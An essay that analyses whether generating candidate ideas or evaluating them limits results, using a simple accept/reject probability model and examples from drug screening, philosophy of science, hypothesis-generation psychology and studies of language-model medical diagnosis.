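# Evaluation as the bottleneck: producing and selecting candidate ideas, answers and explanations in people and machines

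## Candidates, evaluators and what makes one of them the bottleneck

When people and machines solve problems, much of the work consists of proposing possibilities and then deciding which to keep. A doctor lists the illnesses that would fit a patient's symptoms and then orders tests. A language model writes a hundred programs for one task, and a test suite rejects most of them. The result depends on both steps, so anyone who wants to improve it has to choose whether to spend effort on making more and better proposals or on judging the existing ones better.

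Language models have made that choice more pressing, because they can produce proposals for many kinds of question with very little effort. One view is that judgment is therefore now the scarce part. The opposite view is that the right idea was always scarce, and that a thousand mediocre ones can't replace it. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to loosely used words, and some simple arithmetic helps make the words more precise.

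A *candidate* is a proposed explanation, argument, idea, answer, proof or program, before anyone has decided whether to keep it. The *generator* is the person, group or system that proposes candidates. The *evaluator* is whatever selects which candidates to keep, such as a person, a test, a vote, a model or a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof). An *external evaluator* is separate from the generator, such as a reviewer or an experiment. The *bottleneck* is the step at which a given amount of extra effort would most improve the final result. A step can be slow, expensive and full of mistakes without being the bottleneck if fixing it would barely change that result.

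### Blind variation, generate-and-test, Babble and Prune

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the two-step picture an influential form in 1960. He held that a process of blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter by Gary Cziko, quotes this claim and defends it with reservations. Campbell argued that to learn something new, a person has to go beyond what he already knows, where his existing knowledge cannot tell him which step will succeed. Some of his steps must therefore be guesses, and he can tell which ones were useful only in hindsight.

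In Campbell's theory of creativity, an idea is "blind" if whoever proposes it does not yet know whether it will work. Someone who searches a chest of drawers from top to bottom is systematic but still blind. The word caused trouble for decades. Simonton (2022), who had become the theory's most prominent defender among psychologists, concedes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that he wrongly equated blind variations with random ones and wrongly presented the theory as Darwinian. Campbell had done neither. He did not cite Darwin, and drew on older writers such as Alexander Bain, whose version appeared in 1855, before Darwin published his own theory. Simonton now treats blindness as a matter of degree. An idea is fully "sighted" when it comes to mind at once, works, and comes to mind because its author already knew that it would work.

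Critics replied that creative people's ideas are guided, often heavily. Another objection is that Campbell's claim is true by definition and so explains nothing. Cziko answers that knowledge could conceivably arise without selection, and that some kinds of fit do arise that way. For example, a locksmith can press a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks, without trial and error. But this procedure copies information already in the lock, and Cziko thinks Campbell is right about knowledge that nobody had before.

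Campbell's framework also allowed existing knowledge to guide new trials. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, describes his notion of a *vicarious selector*, which is knowledge that has survived earlier tests and that a person uses to screen new trials mentally before carrying them out. An experienced chemist, for example, never makes most of the compounds that a beginner would try. One can describe her as a better generator, or as a generator with a built-in evaluator. The boundary between generating and evaluating moves as people learn, so a comparison of the two has to specify where it lies.

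Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, built the same division into their definition of a problem in the 1970s. For them, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. Many early AI programs ran on this *generate-and-test* cycle. Newell and Simon also pointed out that a good test does not supply a good generator. Checkmate is easy to recognise, but nobody knows a procedure that directly produces winning strategies, so chess programs have to search. With linear equations, by contrast, a pupil who only does the same arithmetic to both sides cannot reach a wrong answer and needs only one candidate, because part of the test is built into the generator.

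In 2018 the pseudonymous blogger alkjash renamed the pair *Babble* and *Prune*, and advised tuning each separately. His typical example of someone who needs this advice is a person who reads far more than he writes. This person's Prune, trained on other people's finished sentences, rejects everything his unpractised Babble produces, so he says nothing. Here the evaluator limits the output because it is too strict for the generator.

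### What "cheap" refers to

The slogan that ideas are cheap can mean that a *candidate* is cheap to produce, which is now plainly true for text and code, or that a *good* candidate is cheap to produce, which does not follow. The cost of a good candidate also depends on the *hit rate*, the share of candidates that are good. At one cent per candidate, a good one costs a dollar on average if one in a hundred is good, and $100,000 if one in ten million is. In many fields nobody knows the hit rate even roughly.

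The slogan is often paired with the claim that judging is easier than producing. Judging a candidate can be far easier than producing a good one, but it can also be far harder than producing just any candidate. In Cziko's example, a thief with a stolen bank card faces 10,000 possible codes. The cash machine checks each code instantly and correctly, but a wrong guess gives no hint about which to try next, so a faster or more accurate machine would not help the thief much. (Whether problems whose solutions are quick to check are also quick to solve is the P versus NP question in computer science.) In drug development, by contrast, drawing a new molecule takes seconds, while finding out whether it cures anybody takes years of trials.

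Some work is hard to judge whatever the comparison. A *hard-to-supervise task* has no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. Evaluators of such work rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality they want, but a proxy can accurately measure the wrong thing. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an example. On a set of school mathematics questions, a small language model answered correctly 20.9% of the time. Choosing among 32 answers with a checker based only on their format gave 21.3%. The checker measured a real property of each answer, but choosing with it was about as accurate as choosing at random.

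### Good or bad, accept or reject

The simplest useful model sorts candidates into good and bad, and verdicts into accept and reject. The generator makes N candidates, each of them good with probability p, the hit rate. The evaluator accepts a good candidate with probability t, the *true-accept rate*, and a bad one with probability f, the *false-accept rate*. If it accepts several, the system submits one of those at random. If it accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. For this arrangement Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula. Write a = tp for the chance that a candidate is good and gets accepted, and s = tp + f(1 − p) for the chance that it gets accepted at all. Then:

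**chance that the chosen candidate is good = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)**

The bracket on the right is the probability that the evaluator accepts at least one candidate. The evaluator rejects each candidate with probability 1 − s, so it rejects all N with probability (1 − s)^N. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are good. Extra candidates move the bracket towards 1 but don't change a/s, so a/s is the *precision ceiling*, the highest probability of success that selection can reach with a given evaluator.

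*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is good, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Machine-learning papers call it pass@N. It approaches 100% as N grows, as long as p is above zero. The *selection gap* is coverage minus the success rate of the chosen candidate. The *generation–verification gap* is how much a model's results improve when it filters its outputs by its own verdicts, though some papers use that name for the selection gap.

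Suppose 1% of a generator's candidates are good, and a seemingly accurate evaluator accepts 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. With 100 candidates, coverage is about 63%, but the system submits a good candidate only about 15% of the time. Out of 10,000 candidates, the evaluator accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so a random pick from the accepted candidates is good 90 times in 585.

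| Candidates (N) | Coverage at p = 1% | Success at p = 1%, f = 5% | Success with f halved to 2.5% | Success with p doubled to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 15.3% | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 15.4% | 26.7% | 26.9% |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 makes it practically certain that at least one is good, but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the success rate. Either halving the false-accept rate or doubling the hit rate raises the ceiling on success to about 27%. With ten candidates, doubling the hit rate nearly doubles the success rate, while halving the false-accept rate barely matters because quite often the evaluator hasn't accepted anything yet. The bottleneck can therefore change with the number of candidates, even when the generator and evaluator stay the same.

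The near-tie at the ceiling has a simple cause. In odds, the ceiling equals

**p/(1 − p) × t/f**

Here the odds that an accepted candidate is good are 1 to 99 multiplied by 18, or 2 to 11. The generator determines the first factor, the odds that a candidate is good before evaluation, and the evaluator determines the second, the ratio of its accept rates for good and bad candidates. Doubling either factor has the same effect on the result, so a laboratory can make up for a poor evaluator with a better generator, or the reverse. Once candidates are plentiful, the bottleneck is whichever factor takes fewer resources to double.

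An evaluator's accuracy means little unless we also know how often the candidates it judges are correct. If the generator's hit rate is 10%, the ceiling for the same evaluator is 67%. If the hit rate is 0.1%, the ceiling is below 2%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for language models on mathematics problems, which is that the share of passes that are false rises as passes become rarer. When human experts rechecked a sample of accepted answers, false ones were more common on problems where the model had needed many attempts before anything passed. This is awkward because people most want to rely on many attempts when a problem is hard.

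When candidates are plentiful, a stricter evaluator helps even though it rejects more good ones. If the evaluator accepts only 45% of good candidates and 0.5% of bad ones, the ceiling rises from 15% to 48%. Success is 29% with 100 candidates and 45% with 300, so extra candidates are useful again. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also notes that, when imperfect checkers are combined, a checker can miss some correct candidates if there are many to choose from and the ones it accepts are reliable. When candidates are few, strictness lowers success. Iyengar reports that an AI agent making one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Adding a model-based filter that discarded patches scoring below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent made no second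 attempt.

The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent, with the same p, t and f each time. Real cases don't always fit these assumptions, and an average over many tasks can hide very different values of p. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The solve rates that Iyengar uses for the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and on those the generator is the bottleneck.

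Whether p stays constant as N grows is also an open question for human creators. Under Simonton's *equal-odds rule*, people who produce more have more successes, but the proportion of successes is unrelated to output. Several studies have challenged the rule, and Simonton now regards its move from single thoughts to finished works as a departure from Campbell's theory. If p falls when people try to produce more, the precision ceiling falls too.

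### Better and worse

Most evaluators can do more than accept or reject. They score candidates, and the system keeps the top one. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse this case under the assumption that true quality and score both follow bell curves, with correlation r between them. Measure both in standard deviations from the average. The expected quality of the winner is then

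**r × (expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve)**

To prove this, we can write each candidate's true quality as r times its score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing the candidate with the top score selects strongly for the first part but not for the remainder, which averages zero among winners, as it does among all candidates.

The expected maximum grows slowly, from about 1.5 for 10 draws to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. An evaluator with r = 0.5 that picks from 100 candidates therefore gains about 1.25 standard deviations over a random pick. Increasing the number of candidates to 1,000 raises the gain to 1.62, while keeping 100 candidates and improving the correlation to 0.65 raises it to 1.63. A better generator could achieve about the same result by raising the average quality of all candidates by 0.38 standard deviations, or by making their quality vary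 about 30% more, as long as the evaluator's correlation stays at 0.5.

Reddy and Karmakar also derive a rule of thumb for how many more candidates a worse evaluator needs. To match what a perfect evaluator achieves with N candidates, an evaluator with correlation r needs N^(1/r²). At r = 0.5 the exponent is 4, so matching a perfect evaluator with 16 candidates would take 65,536. But the rule holds only in the limit of very large N, and for N = 16 it overestimates the number about 24-fold. The exact calculation gives roughly 2,700, which is still far more than 16, but a generator that uses few resources per candidate might well produce that many.

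The bell-curve assumption matters because picking a winner depends on how well the evaluator ranks the candidates near the top, which an overall correlation can overstate or understate. In Reddy and Karmakar's own tests, some language-model judges had a correlation with the truth of only about 0.12 but still achieved 74% of a perfect evaluator's value with 32 candidates. In an artificial programming task, an evaluator with a correlation near 0.5 achieved only 32% with 4,096 candidates.

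More selection can also make the result worse, which the model rules out. Reddy and Karmakar built a toy world of four-step programs in which running a program shows how good it is. They compared selecting programs by running them with selecting them by a simple statistical judge that only counted which instructions appeared. With 2,048 candidates, running the programs raised average quality from 0.08 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the statistical judge, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.10, while the judge's scores kept rising. A large enough set of candidates contains poor programs that the judge happens to overrate, and a search for the highest score finds them. In their larger test world, quality levelled off instead of collapsing, so the risk of decline depends on the domain.

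### Screening for drugs

Drug discovery is an important application of this arithmetic. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Over part of the same period, chemists became perhaps 800 times more productive at making drug-like molecules, and the cost of testing a library of them against a target fell tenfold. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) ask why approvals per dollar fell while making and testing molecules became so much more efficient.

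They treat research as a series of filters, from laboratory assays through animal studies to clinical trials. Each filter multiplies the odds that a surviving molecule would eventually win approval by the filter's true-accept rate divided by its false-accept rate. This is the odds formula above, with one factor for each stage. They then simulate a large population of molecules in which a screening result correlates to some degree with success in patients, and they call that correlation *predictive validity*. In their model, high throughput allows a laboratory to be choosy, because one that screens a million molecules can keep only the best handful.

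Their central result is for searches in which good molecules are rare, at one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Over much of that range, changing the correlation by 0.1 (from 0.4 to 0.5, say) affects the share of correct choices more than changing throughput tenfold. They suspect that most people in the industry would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise and celebrate a tenfold gain in speed. Higher throughput helps when the correlation is already high and good molecules are very rare, but when the correlation is low, even several orders of magnitude more screening achieves almost nothing.

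Combining several mediocre tests works less well than using one good test. In one of their simulations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good molecule for every 14 screened. With two tests at 0.7, finding one takes 33 molecules, and with three at 0.6 it takes 70. A second test can even lower the share of correct choices if it agrees closely with the first and only weakly with what happens in patients. Iyengar finds a similar pattern when language models do the judging. Of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right ones by less than 3%, which made the evaluator's ratio slightly worse. Nine verdicts helped on a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

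Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that screening models that predict well lead to cures, after which researchers move on from those diseases. This would leave the diseases for which the available models predict badly, and researchers would keep using those models because they have nothing better. A fall in the average correlation could then cancel out enormous gains in speed. The simulation shows that this would be enough to explain the decline, but not that it happened, since almost nobody measures the predictive validity of a screening model directly. Scannell and Bosley call the figure for a new model "an educated guess at best". People who think good hypotheses are the scarce input would look first at the other factor in the equations, the quality of the molecules that enter the first filter, which Scannell and Bosley deliberately leave aside.

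### The price of a verdict

So far every candidate has received a verdict. In practice verdicts cost money and time, and the bill can decide the matter before accuracy does. A candidate turns out to be both good and accepted with probability tp, so finding one takes 1/(tp) candidates on average, and each of them has to be generated and judged:

**cost of one good accepted candidate = (generation cost + evaluation cost) / (tp)**

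Suppose a model writes a research proposal for one cent and an expert charges $50 to assess it, with the same 1% hit rate and 90% true-accept rate as before. Getting one good proposal accepted then takes 111 assessments and costs about $5,560. Making generation free would save only $1.11 of that. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical treatment of discovery by AI, concludes more generally that when checking costs far more than generating, the amount of checking determines the pace of discovery.

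Doubling the hit rate halves the $5,560, and so does halving the expert's fee. Even when evaluation accounts for nearly all of the cost, the most effective way to reduce it may be to send the expert better proposals, so money shouldn't automatically go only to the evaluator.

A cheap filter in front of the expert can cut costs and improve accuracy. If an automatic screen costs ten cents per proposal and passes 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, the expert reads only 107 of 1,000 proposals, of which 8 are good. The cost per good accepted proposal falls to about $760, and the share of accepted proposals that are good rises from 15% to 59%. Both figures assume that the screen and the expert make unrelated mistakes. If the bad proposals that get past the screen are fluent enough to fool the expert too, much of the gain in accuracy disappears.

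An evaluator's speed can be the limit even when money is not. An expert who assesses 20 proposals a week needs five or six weeks to find a good one at the original hit rate, and speeding up the generator from 1,000 proposals a week to 10,000 only lengthens the queue. Evaluation errors also affect later candidates when a system learns from what it has kept. In *NOVA*'s model of such a system, each false accept shapes the next round of candidates, so the system repeats the mistake and reinforces it.

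Evaluation can therefore be the bottleneck because evaluators make too many errors or because they judge too few candidates, and fixing one problem may worsen the other. Hiring more experts of the same quality shortens the queue but leaves the precision ceiling at 15%. Asking each expert to spend twice as long on a candidate might halve the false accepts and raise the ceiling to 27%, but each verdict would cost $100 and there would be half as many each week.

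## Hypotheses and diagnoses: whether the right explanation gets proposed

Several philosophers think that most of the work of explaining something is done by the time someone has the right explanation in mind. Finding out which explanation is true can seem like the harder part, because anyone can think of several reasons why a car won't start or why a patient has a fever. Psychologists have tested how people come up with hypotheses, and studies of medical diagnosis now show how often the right diagnosis is among the candidates listed and how often it is listed first.

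### Guessing better than chance

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word *abduction* for the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that might explain it. In his 1903 lectures on pragmatism, he asked how that step ever succeeds. A physicist who meets a new phenomenon could attribute it to the conjunctions of the planets, or to a mystical word that the dowager empress of China pronounced a year ago. Peirce thought there might be trillions of trillions of such hypotheses, only one of them true, yet physicists get close to it within a dozen guesses. If there were 10^24 hypotheses, a dozen random guesses would include the true one only about once in 10^23 attempts, so physicists are not guessing at random.

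Peirce eventually attributed their success to instinct, arguing that human minds have some affinity for the truth because they developed in a world with natural laws. Paavola notes in *Peircean abduction* that Peirce had explicitly rejected this role for instinct in earlier writings, and that the later view makes it unclear whether abduction is a kind of reasoning at all. The instinct also has a mixed record. Physicians blamed fevers on an imbalance of the humours for many centuries, and Peirce's physicist was helped by working in a mature science that had already ruled out the planets and the empress as causes.

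Scholars still disagree about whether Peirce's abduction produces hypotheses or is a procedure for deciding which of the available hypotheses most deserves a test. Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* tries to reconcile the two readings. Either way, Peirce thought abduction gives a person a reason to investigate a hypothesis but no grounds for believing it.

### Counting the evidence behind a hunch

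In 1919 British astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight, and the amount matched the prediction of general relativity. When someone asked Einstein what he would have done if the measurement had contradicted general relativity, he reportedly answered that he would have felt sorry for the Lord, because the theory was correct. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this confidence in his 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*.

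Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds on a hypothesis. If a hypothesis starts as one of 100 million equally likely alternatives, bringing it to even odds takes about 27 bits, because doubling 27 times multiplies by about 134 million. Going from even odds to 99% takes fewer than seven more. So about four-fifths of the evidence is needed to single out the hypothesis, and the rest to confirm it. Yudkowsky argues that hunches need this evidence too, because a brain can't reliably pick one target out of millions without information about where it is. He adds that Einstein is unlikely to have had exactly enough evidence to find his equations, and probably had more, which gave him good reason to be sure of them before anyone looked at an eclipse.

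Einstein had a lot to guide his search for the equations of gravity. They had to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak, and had to explain why all bodies fall at the same rate. Even so, he published the wrong field equations with Marcel Grossmann in 1913, and went through further versions in November 1915 before he reached the final ones.

A reader's comment under *Einstein's Arrogance* objects that most theorists are sure of their theories and wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. In a later discussion of the essay, another reader argues that the surplus step breaks a rule Yudkowsky defends elsewhere, that nobody can expect in advance to become more confident. Both objections concern Einstein's confidence more than the bit count, but luck matters for the count too. A single guess can be correct without any evidence, but a method that is right about half the time needs 27 bits.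 With 100 million alternatives, it would take tens of millions of theorists to produce one success by luck alone, and physics has never had that many. The weak point is the figure of 100 million, which is an illustration, because nobody knows how to count the possible theories of gravity.

### The best of a bad lot

Many philosophers hold that scientists go further than Peirce's abduction and accept the best available explanation as probably true. They call this *inference to the best explanation*. Douven (2025) notes in *Supplement to Abduction* that Peirce never mentions a "best" explanation. The best-known objection to this kind of inference comes from Bas van Fraassen, who argued in 1989 that scientists can only compare theories somebody has thought of, so the winner "may well be the best of a bad lot".

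Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, argue in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the objection holds even if the best of all possible explanations is nearly always true. A scientist would still need to assume that she has thought of that explanation. In the success formula, coverage limits the result however good the evaluator is.

Peter Lipton and Stathis Psillos replied that scientists who can rank theories reliably can also propose good ones. Reliable ranking requires background knowledge that is mostly right, and the same knowledge guides which theories occur to them. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds these replies unconvincing and argues instead that a belief's justification doesn't depend on comparing rivals. *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality* (2021) points out that the objection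 assumes the truth is always more likely to be among the ideas nobody has considered, which is a strong assumption for everyday problems such as a blocked drain.

In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) changes the rule of inference so that a person may infer the best explanation only once he has justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which happens fairly late in an inquiry. This seems to me the most useful reply to van Fraassen for anyone who has to act on it, though Davey concedes a good deal to him by requiring people to check the list of candidate explanations before trusting their choice.

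### Darwin's theory of inheritance

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, including alternatives that later scientists accepted. He makes this argument in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006) and a book of the same year. One of his main cases is Darwin's account of heredity.

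Darwin believed, like most of his contemporaries, that the use or disuse of a limb could affect a person's children. He wondered how a change in an arm could reach the reproductive cells. In 1868 he published an answer he called *pangenesis*, in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles, or gemmules. These gather in the reproductive organs, and each grows into the corresponding part of the offspring. The theory covered a wide range of facts. It held that children resemble both parents because they receive gemmules from both, that a trait can skip a generation because gemmules can lie dormant, and that a newt can regrow a leg because it still has leg gemmules.

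On Stanford's account, Darwin did not consider that a parent's body might contribute nothing to the child's. The two could look alike because both grew from the same line of hereditary material, like two prints from one negative. August Weismann developed this idea in the 1880s. Before that, Francis Galton had tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and then breeding them. The young showed no sign of the foreign blood, and Darwin replied that he had never said gemmules travel in blood. Galton's result was useful evidence against pangenesis, but it did not provide an alternative explanation.

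Stanford concludes that today's theories about remote parts of nature probably have unconceived rivals too, and that we should withhold belief in them. *Presume It Not*, a reply covering the same history, argues that biologists have long known that inferring the best explanation is risky. Darwin himself called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis". *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010) adds that he first worked it out in the 1840s, and that by 1868 it no longer fitted the latest research on cells. This suggests that Victorian biologists were not gullible, but those who doubted pangenesis were no closer to proposing the right theory.

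Other critics point out that science now has far more people and money, and so searches more thoroughly. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants make scientists more conservative about what they propose. Extra scientists help only if they look in different places and somebody listens to them. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, two years before pangenesis appeared, and almost nobody took them up until 1900.

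### Popper on free conjecture

Karl Popper (1902–1994) thought that philosophers of science should leave the origin of hypotheses to psychology. In his view, a theory could come from a dream without this affecting its merit. Scientists should test it by deriving predictions that would probably fail if the theory were false, and then trying hard to make them fail. The eclipse measurement was his favourite example of such a severe test. He preferred bold theories because they rule out more, even though this makes them less likely to be true before testing.

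A severe test is an evaluator with a low false-accept rate. Suppose that only one of 100 million theories is true, and that the true theory always passes a test while false ones pass once in 1,000. If a scientist picks a theory at random and it passes, the chance that it is true is still only about 1 in 100,000. To find the true theory by testing random picks, she would have to run about 50 million experiments on average. Scientists can therefore conjecture as freely as Popper liked only if experiments take almost no time or money, or if something has already reduced the number of candidate theories.

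Popper would have rejected this calculation. He didn't think that passing tests made a theory probable, and he wanted scientists to keep the best-tested theory only until a better one came along. His position is consistent and avoids the bad-lot problem, because it doesn't involve inferring that the best-tested theory is true. It is harder for a doctor to adopt, because treating a patient requires acting on a diagnosis.

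### Hypotheses that don't come to mind

Popper's ideas influenced the British psychologist Peter Wason, who in 1960 published an experiment in which guesses were easy to test. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose any other three numbers, and each time he told them correctly whether these fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident.

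The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement. Another 22 announced at least one wrong rule, and one never announced any. A student who thought of "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" every time, and become sure that this was the rule.

Psychologists often cite Wason's result as proof that people look for confirmation. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that trying examples that fit one's hypothesis is often a sensible strategy, and that it fails here because the true rule is broader than the guess. A student has little reason to try 3, 7, 50 unless he has thought of a broader rule. In a 1980 study, Ryan Tweney and colleagues told students to look for two rules instead of one, called DAX and MED, where every triple fitted one or the other. About 60% of the students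 got the rule right at their first announcement. Having a second hypothesis to develop gave them a reason to try numbers that didn't fit the first. So at least part of Wason's result comes from students not thinking of the right hypothesis, even though it looked like poor testing.

People give little weight to "none of the above", so adding it to a list may not solve the bad-lot problem, even though it guarantees that the list includes the truth. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave participants a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, and with the full diagram they gave "all other problems" 8%.

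Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches a total of 39%, so "all other problems" should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. When the researchers instead removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, it should have risen to 61% but reached only 23%. Experienced mechanics also gave the missing branches too little weight. People moved most of the missing probability to the causes they could see, so leaving out causes made them more confident in each one that remained.

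Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman proposed a mechanism for such errors in *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (2017). In their model, a person starts from a hypothesis that the situation suggests, thinks of a similar one, moves to it if it is more probable (and occasionally if it is less), and repeats. After very many steps, the person would have considered each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, so their estimates would be correct. But people stop after a few steps, when the hypotheses they are considering are still similar to the first.

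The researchers tested this by asking people about imaginary scenes, such as how likely it is that a scene with a table in it also contains an object whose name begins with C. People gave higher estimates when the question mentioned a chair, a computer or a curtain as examples, and lower ones when it mentioned a cow, a canoe or a cannon, although the question was logically the same. In the model, each new hypothesis resembles the previous one, so another five minutes' thought may add less than the formula for coverage predicts, because the formula assumes independent draws.

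### How doctors make a shortlist

Doctors call their list of possible explanations for a patient's illness the *differential diagnosis*. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched experienced physicians interview actors who played patients. Their book *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) reports that the physicians formed their first hypotheses within minutes, usually kept about four or five in mind, and used the rest of the interview to test them. The better diagnosticians used the same method as the others and did well on the kinds of cases they knew about.

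A short early list of diagnoses saves effort but can leave out the right one without anyone noticing. Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. They counted 320 mistakes in the doctors' thinking, of which only 11 came from inadequate knowledge. The most common mistake was *premature closure*, where a doctor finds a diagnosis that seems to fit and stops considering others.

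Premature closure is hard to classify as a failure of generation or of evaluation, because the right diagnosis may never get proposed if the evaluator accepts an earlier candidate too easily. Graber and his colleagues looked only at errors and knew how each case had ended, so they couldn't say how often stopping early had worked well. That limit is hard to avoid with this study design.

### On the list or at the top

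Studies that collect ranked lists of diagnoses make it easier to separate failures of generation, where the right diagnosis isn't on the list, from failures of selection, where it is on the list but not in first place.

Most of these studies use the case conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series of difficult hospital cases dating from 1923. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 302 of them to 20 doctors. The doctors first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised the list using either search tools or AMIE, a Google language model built for diagnosis, alongside the usual tools. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, tested OpenAI's o3 on 377 cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large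 language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested the older o1-preview on 143. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* covers lists that GPT-4, an even older model, made for 392 published case reports.

o3 listed the right diagnosis among its top ten in 84% of cases and put it first in 60%. Generation therefore failed in the 16% of cases where the right diagnosis was not listed, and selection failed in the 24% where it was listed but not first. Perfect ranking of the same lists would raise the first-place rate to 84%. If the right diagnosis were always listed, and o3 ranked it first as often as it does now when it is listed, the rate would be 60/84, or 71%. The table gives the same calculations for the others.

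| Who made the list | Right diagnosis first | If ranking were perfect | If the right diagnosis were always listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, unaided | 16% | 34% | 47% |
| Doctors with search | 24% | 45% | 55% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25% | 52% | 49% |
| AMIE alone | 29% | 59% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 87% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 52% | 78% | 66% |
| o3 | 60% | 84% | 71% |

The cases and graders differ, so it is safer to compare numbers within a row than between studies. Unaided doctors would gain far more from better lists than from better ranking. Doctors who used AMIE would gain about equally from either, and the models would gain far more from better ranking, so a good generator had moved the bottleneck towards selection.

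The last column assumes that newly listed diagnoses would be ranked first as often as the old ones, which is probably too optimistic. Compared with search, AMIE put the right diagnosis on seven more lists per hundred, but raised the share of lists that ranked it first by less than one percentage point. Many doctors using AMIE had the right diagnosis on their list but ranked another one above it.

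### How long a list may be

A list of every known disease would always include the right diagnosis, so these figures depend on how long the lists are. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd makes this criticism of Brodeur and colleagues, who set no limit on length and didn't penalize wrong entries. A model can do well under those rules by listing every diagnosis it can generate. The criticism is fair, but length doesn't explain AMIE's lead over doctors. When McDuff and colleagues cut each of AMIE's lists to the number of diagnoses the doctor had given, the lists still included the right one in 59% of cases.

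Ten diagnoses is also a short list compared with the number of possible diseases. If there were 10,000 equally likely diseases, narrowing them to ten would take about 10 bits of evidence, and choosing among the ten would take another 3.3. By this count, generating the list accounts for three-quarters of the evidence needed, even though o3 fails more often at choosing from the list than at generating it.

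Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, seem to find the opposite of what the table shows. They took 21 models step by step through 29 teaching cases, and the models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. However, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that all of the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once they had all the information. Rao and colleagues think the models settle on one answer too early, which would be premature closure.

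But their scoring gave credit only for a list with every correct disease and no incorrect one, so a model that named all the right diseases still failed if it added a wrong one. To show premature closure, they would have to count missed diseases separately from wrong additions. They also left the models' optional reasoning settings off.

### What evidence adds

Published cases also make proposing the right diagnosis look easier than it is on a ward, because someone has already chosen which facts to include, and many of the test results are there because a doctor suspected something. Buckley and colleagues measured part of this effect by revealing each case in stages. After the first event in the patient's history, o3 listed the right diagnosis in only 27% of cases, and by the fifth this had risen by 29 percentage points. Over the whole case, the average position of the right diagnosis, when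 it was listed, improved by only a quarter of a place. The new evidence mostly helped o3 get the disease onto the list rather than rank it higher, much as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, although the later average positions include harder cases that were missing from the earlier ones.

Brodeur and colleagues saw a related pattern in 76 real emergency-room patients. At triage, when little is known, OpenAI's o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67%, against 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors. By admission, when more was known, the figures were 82%, 79% and 70%, so both doctors had narrowed the gap.

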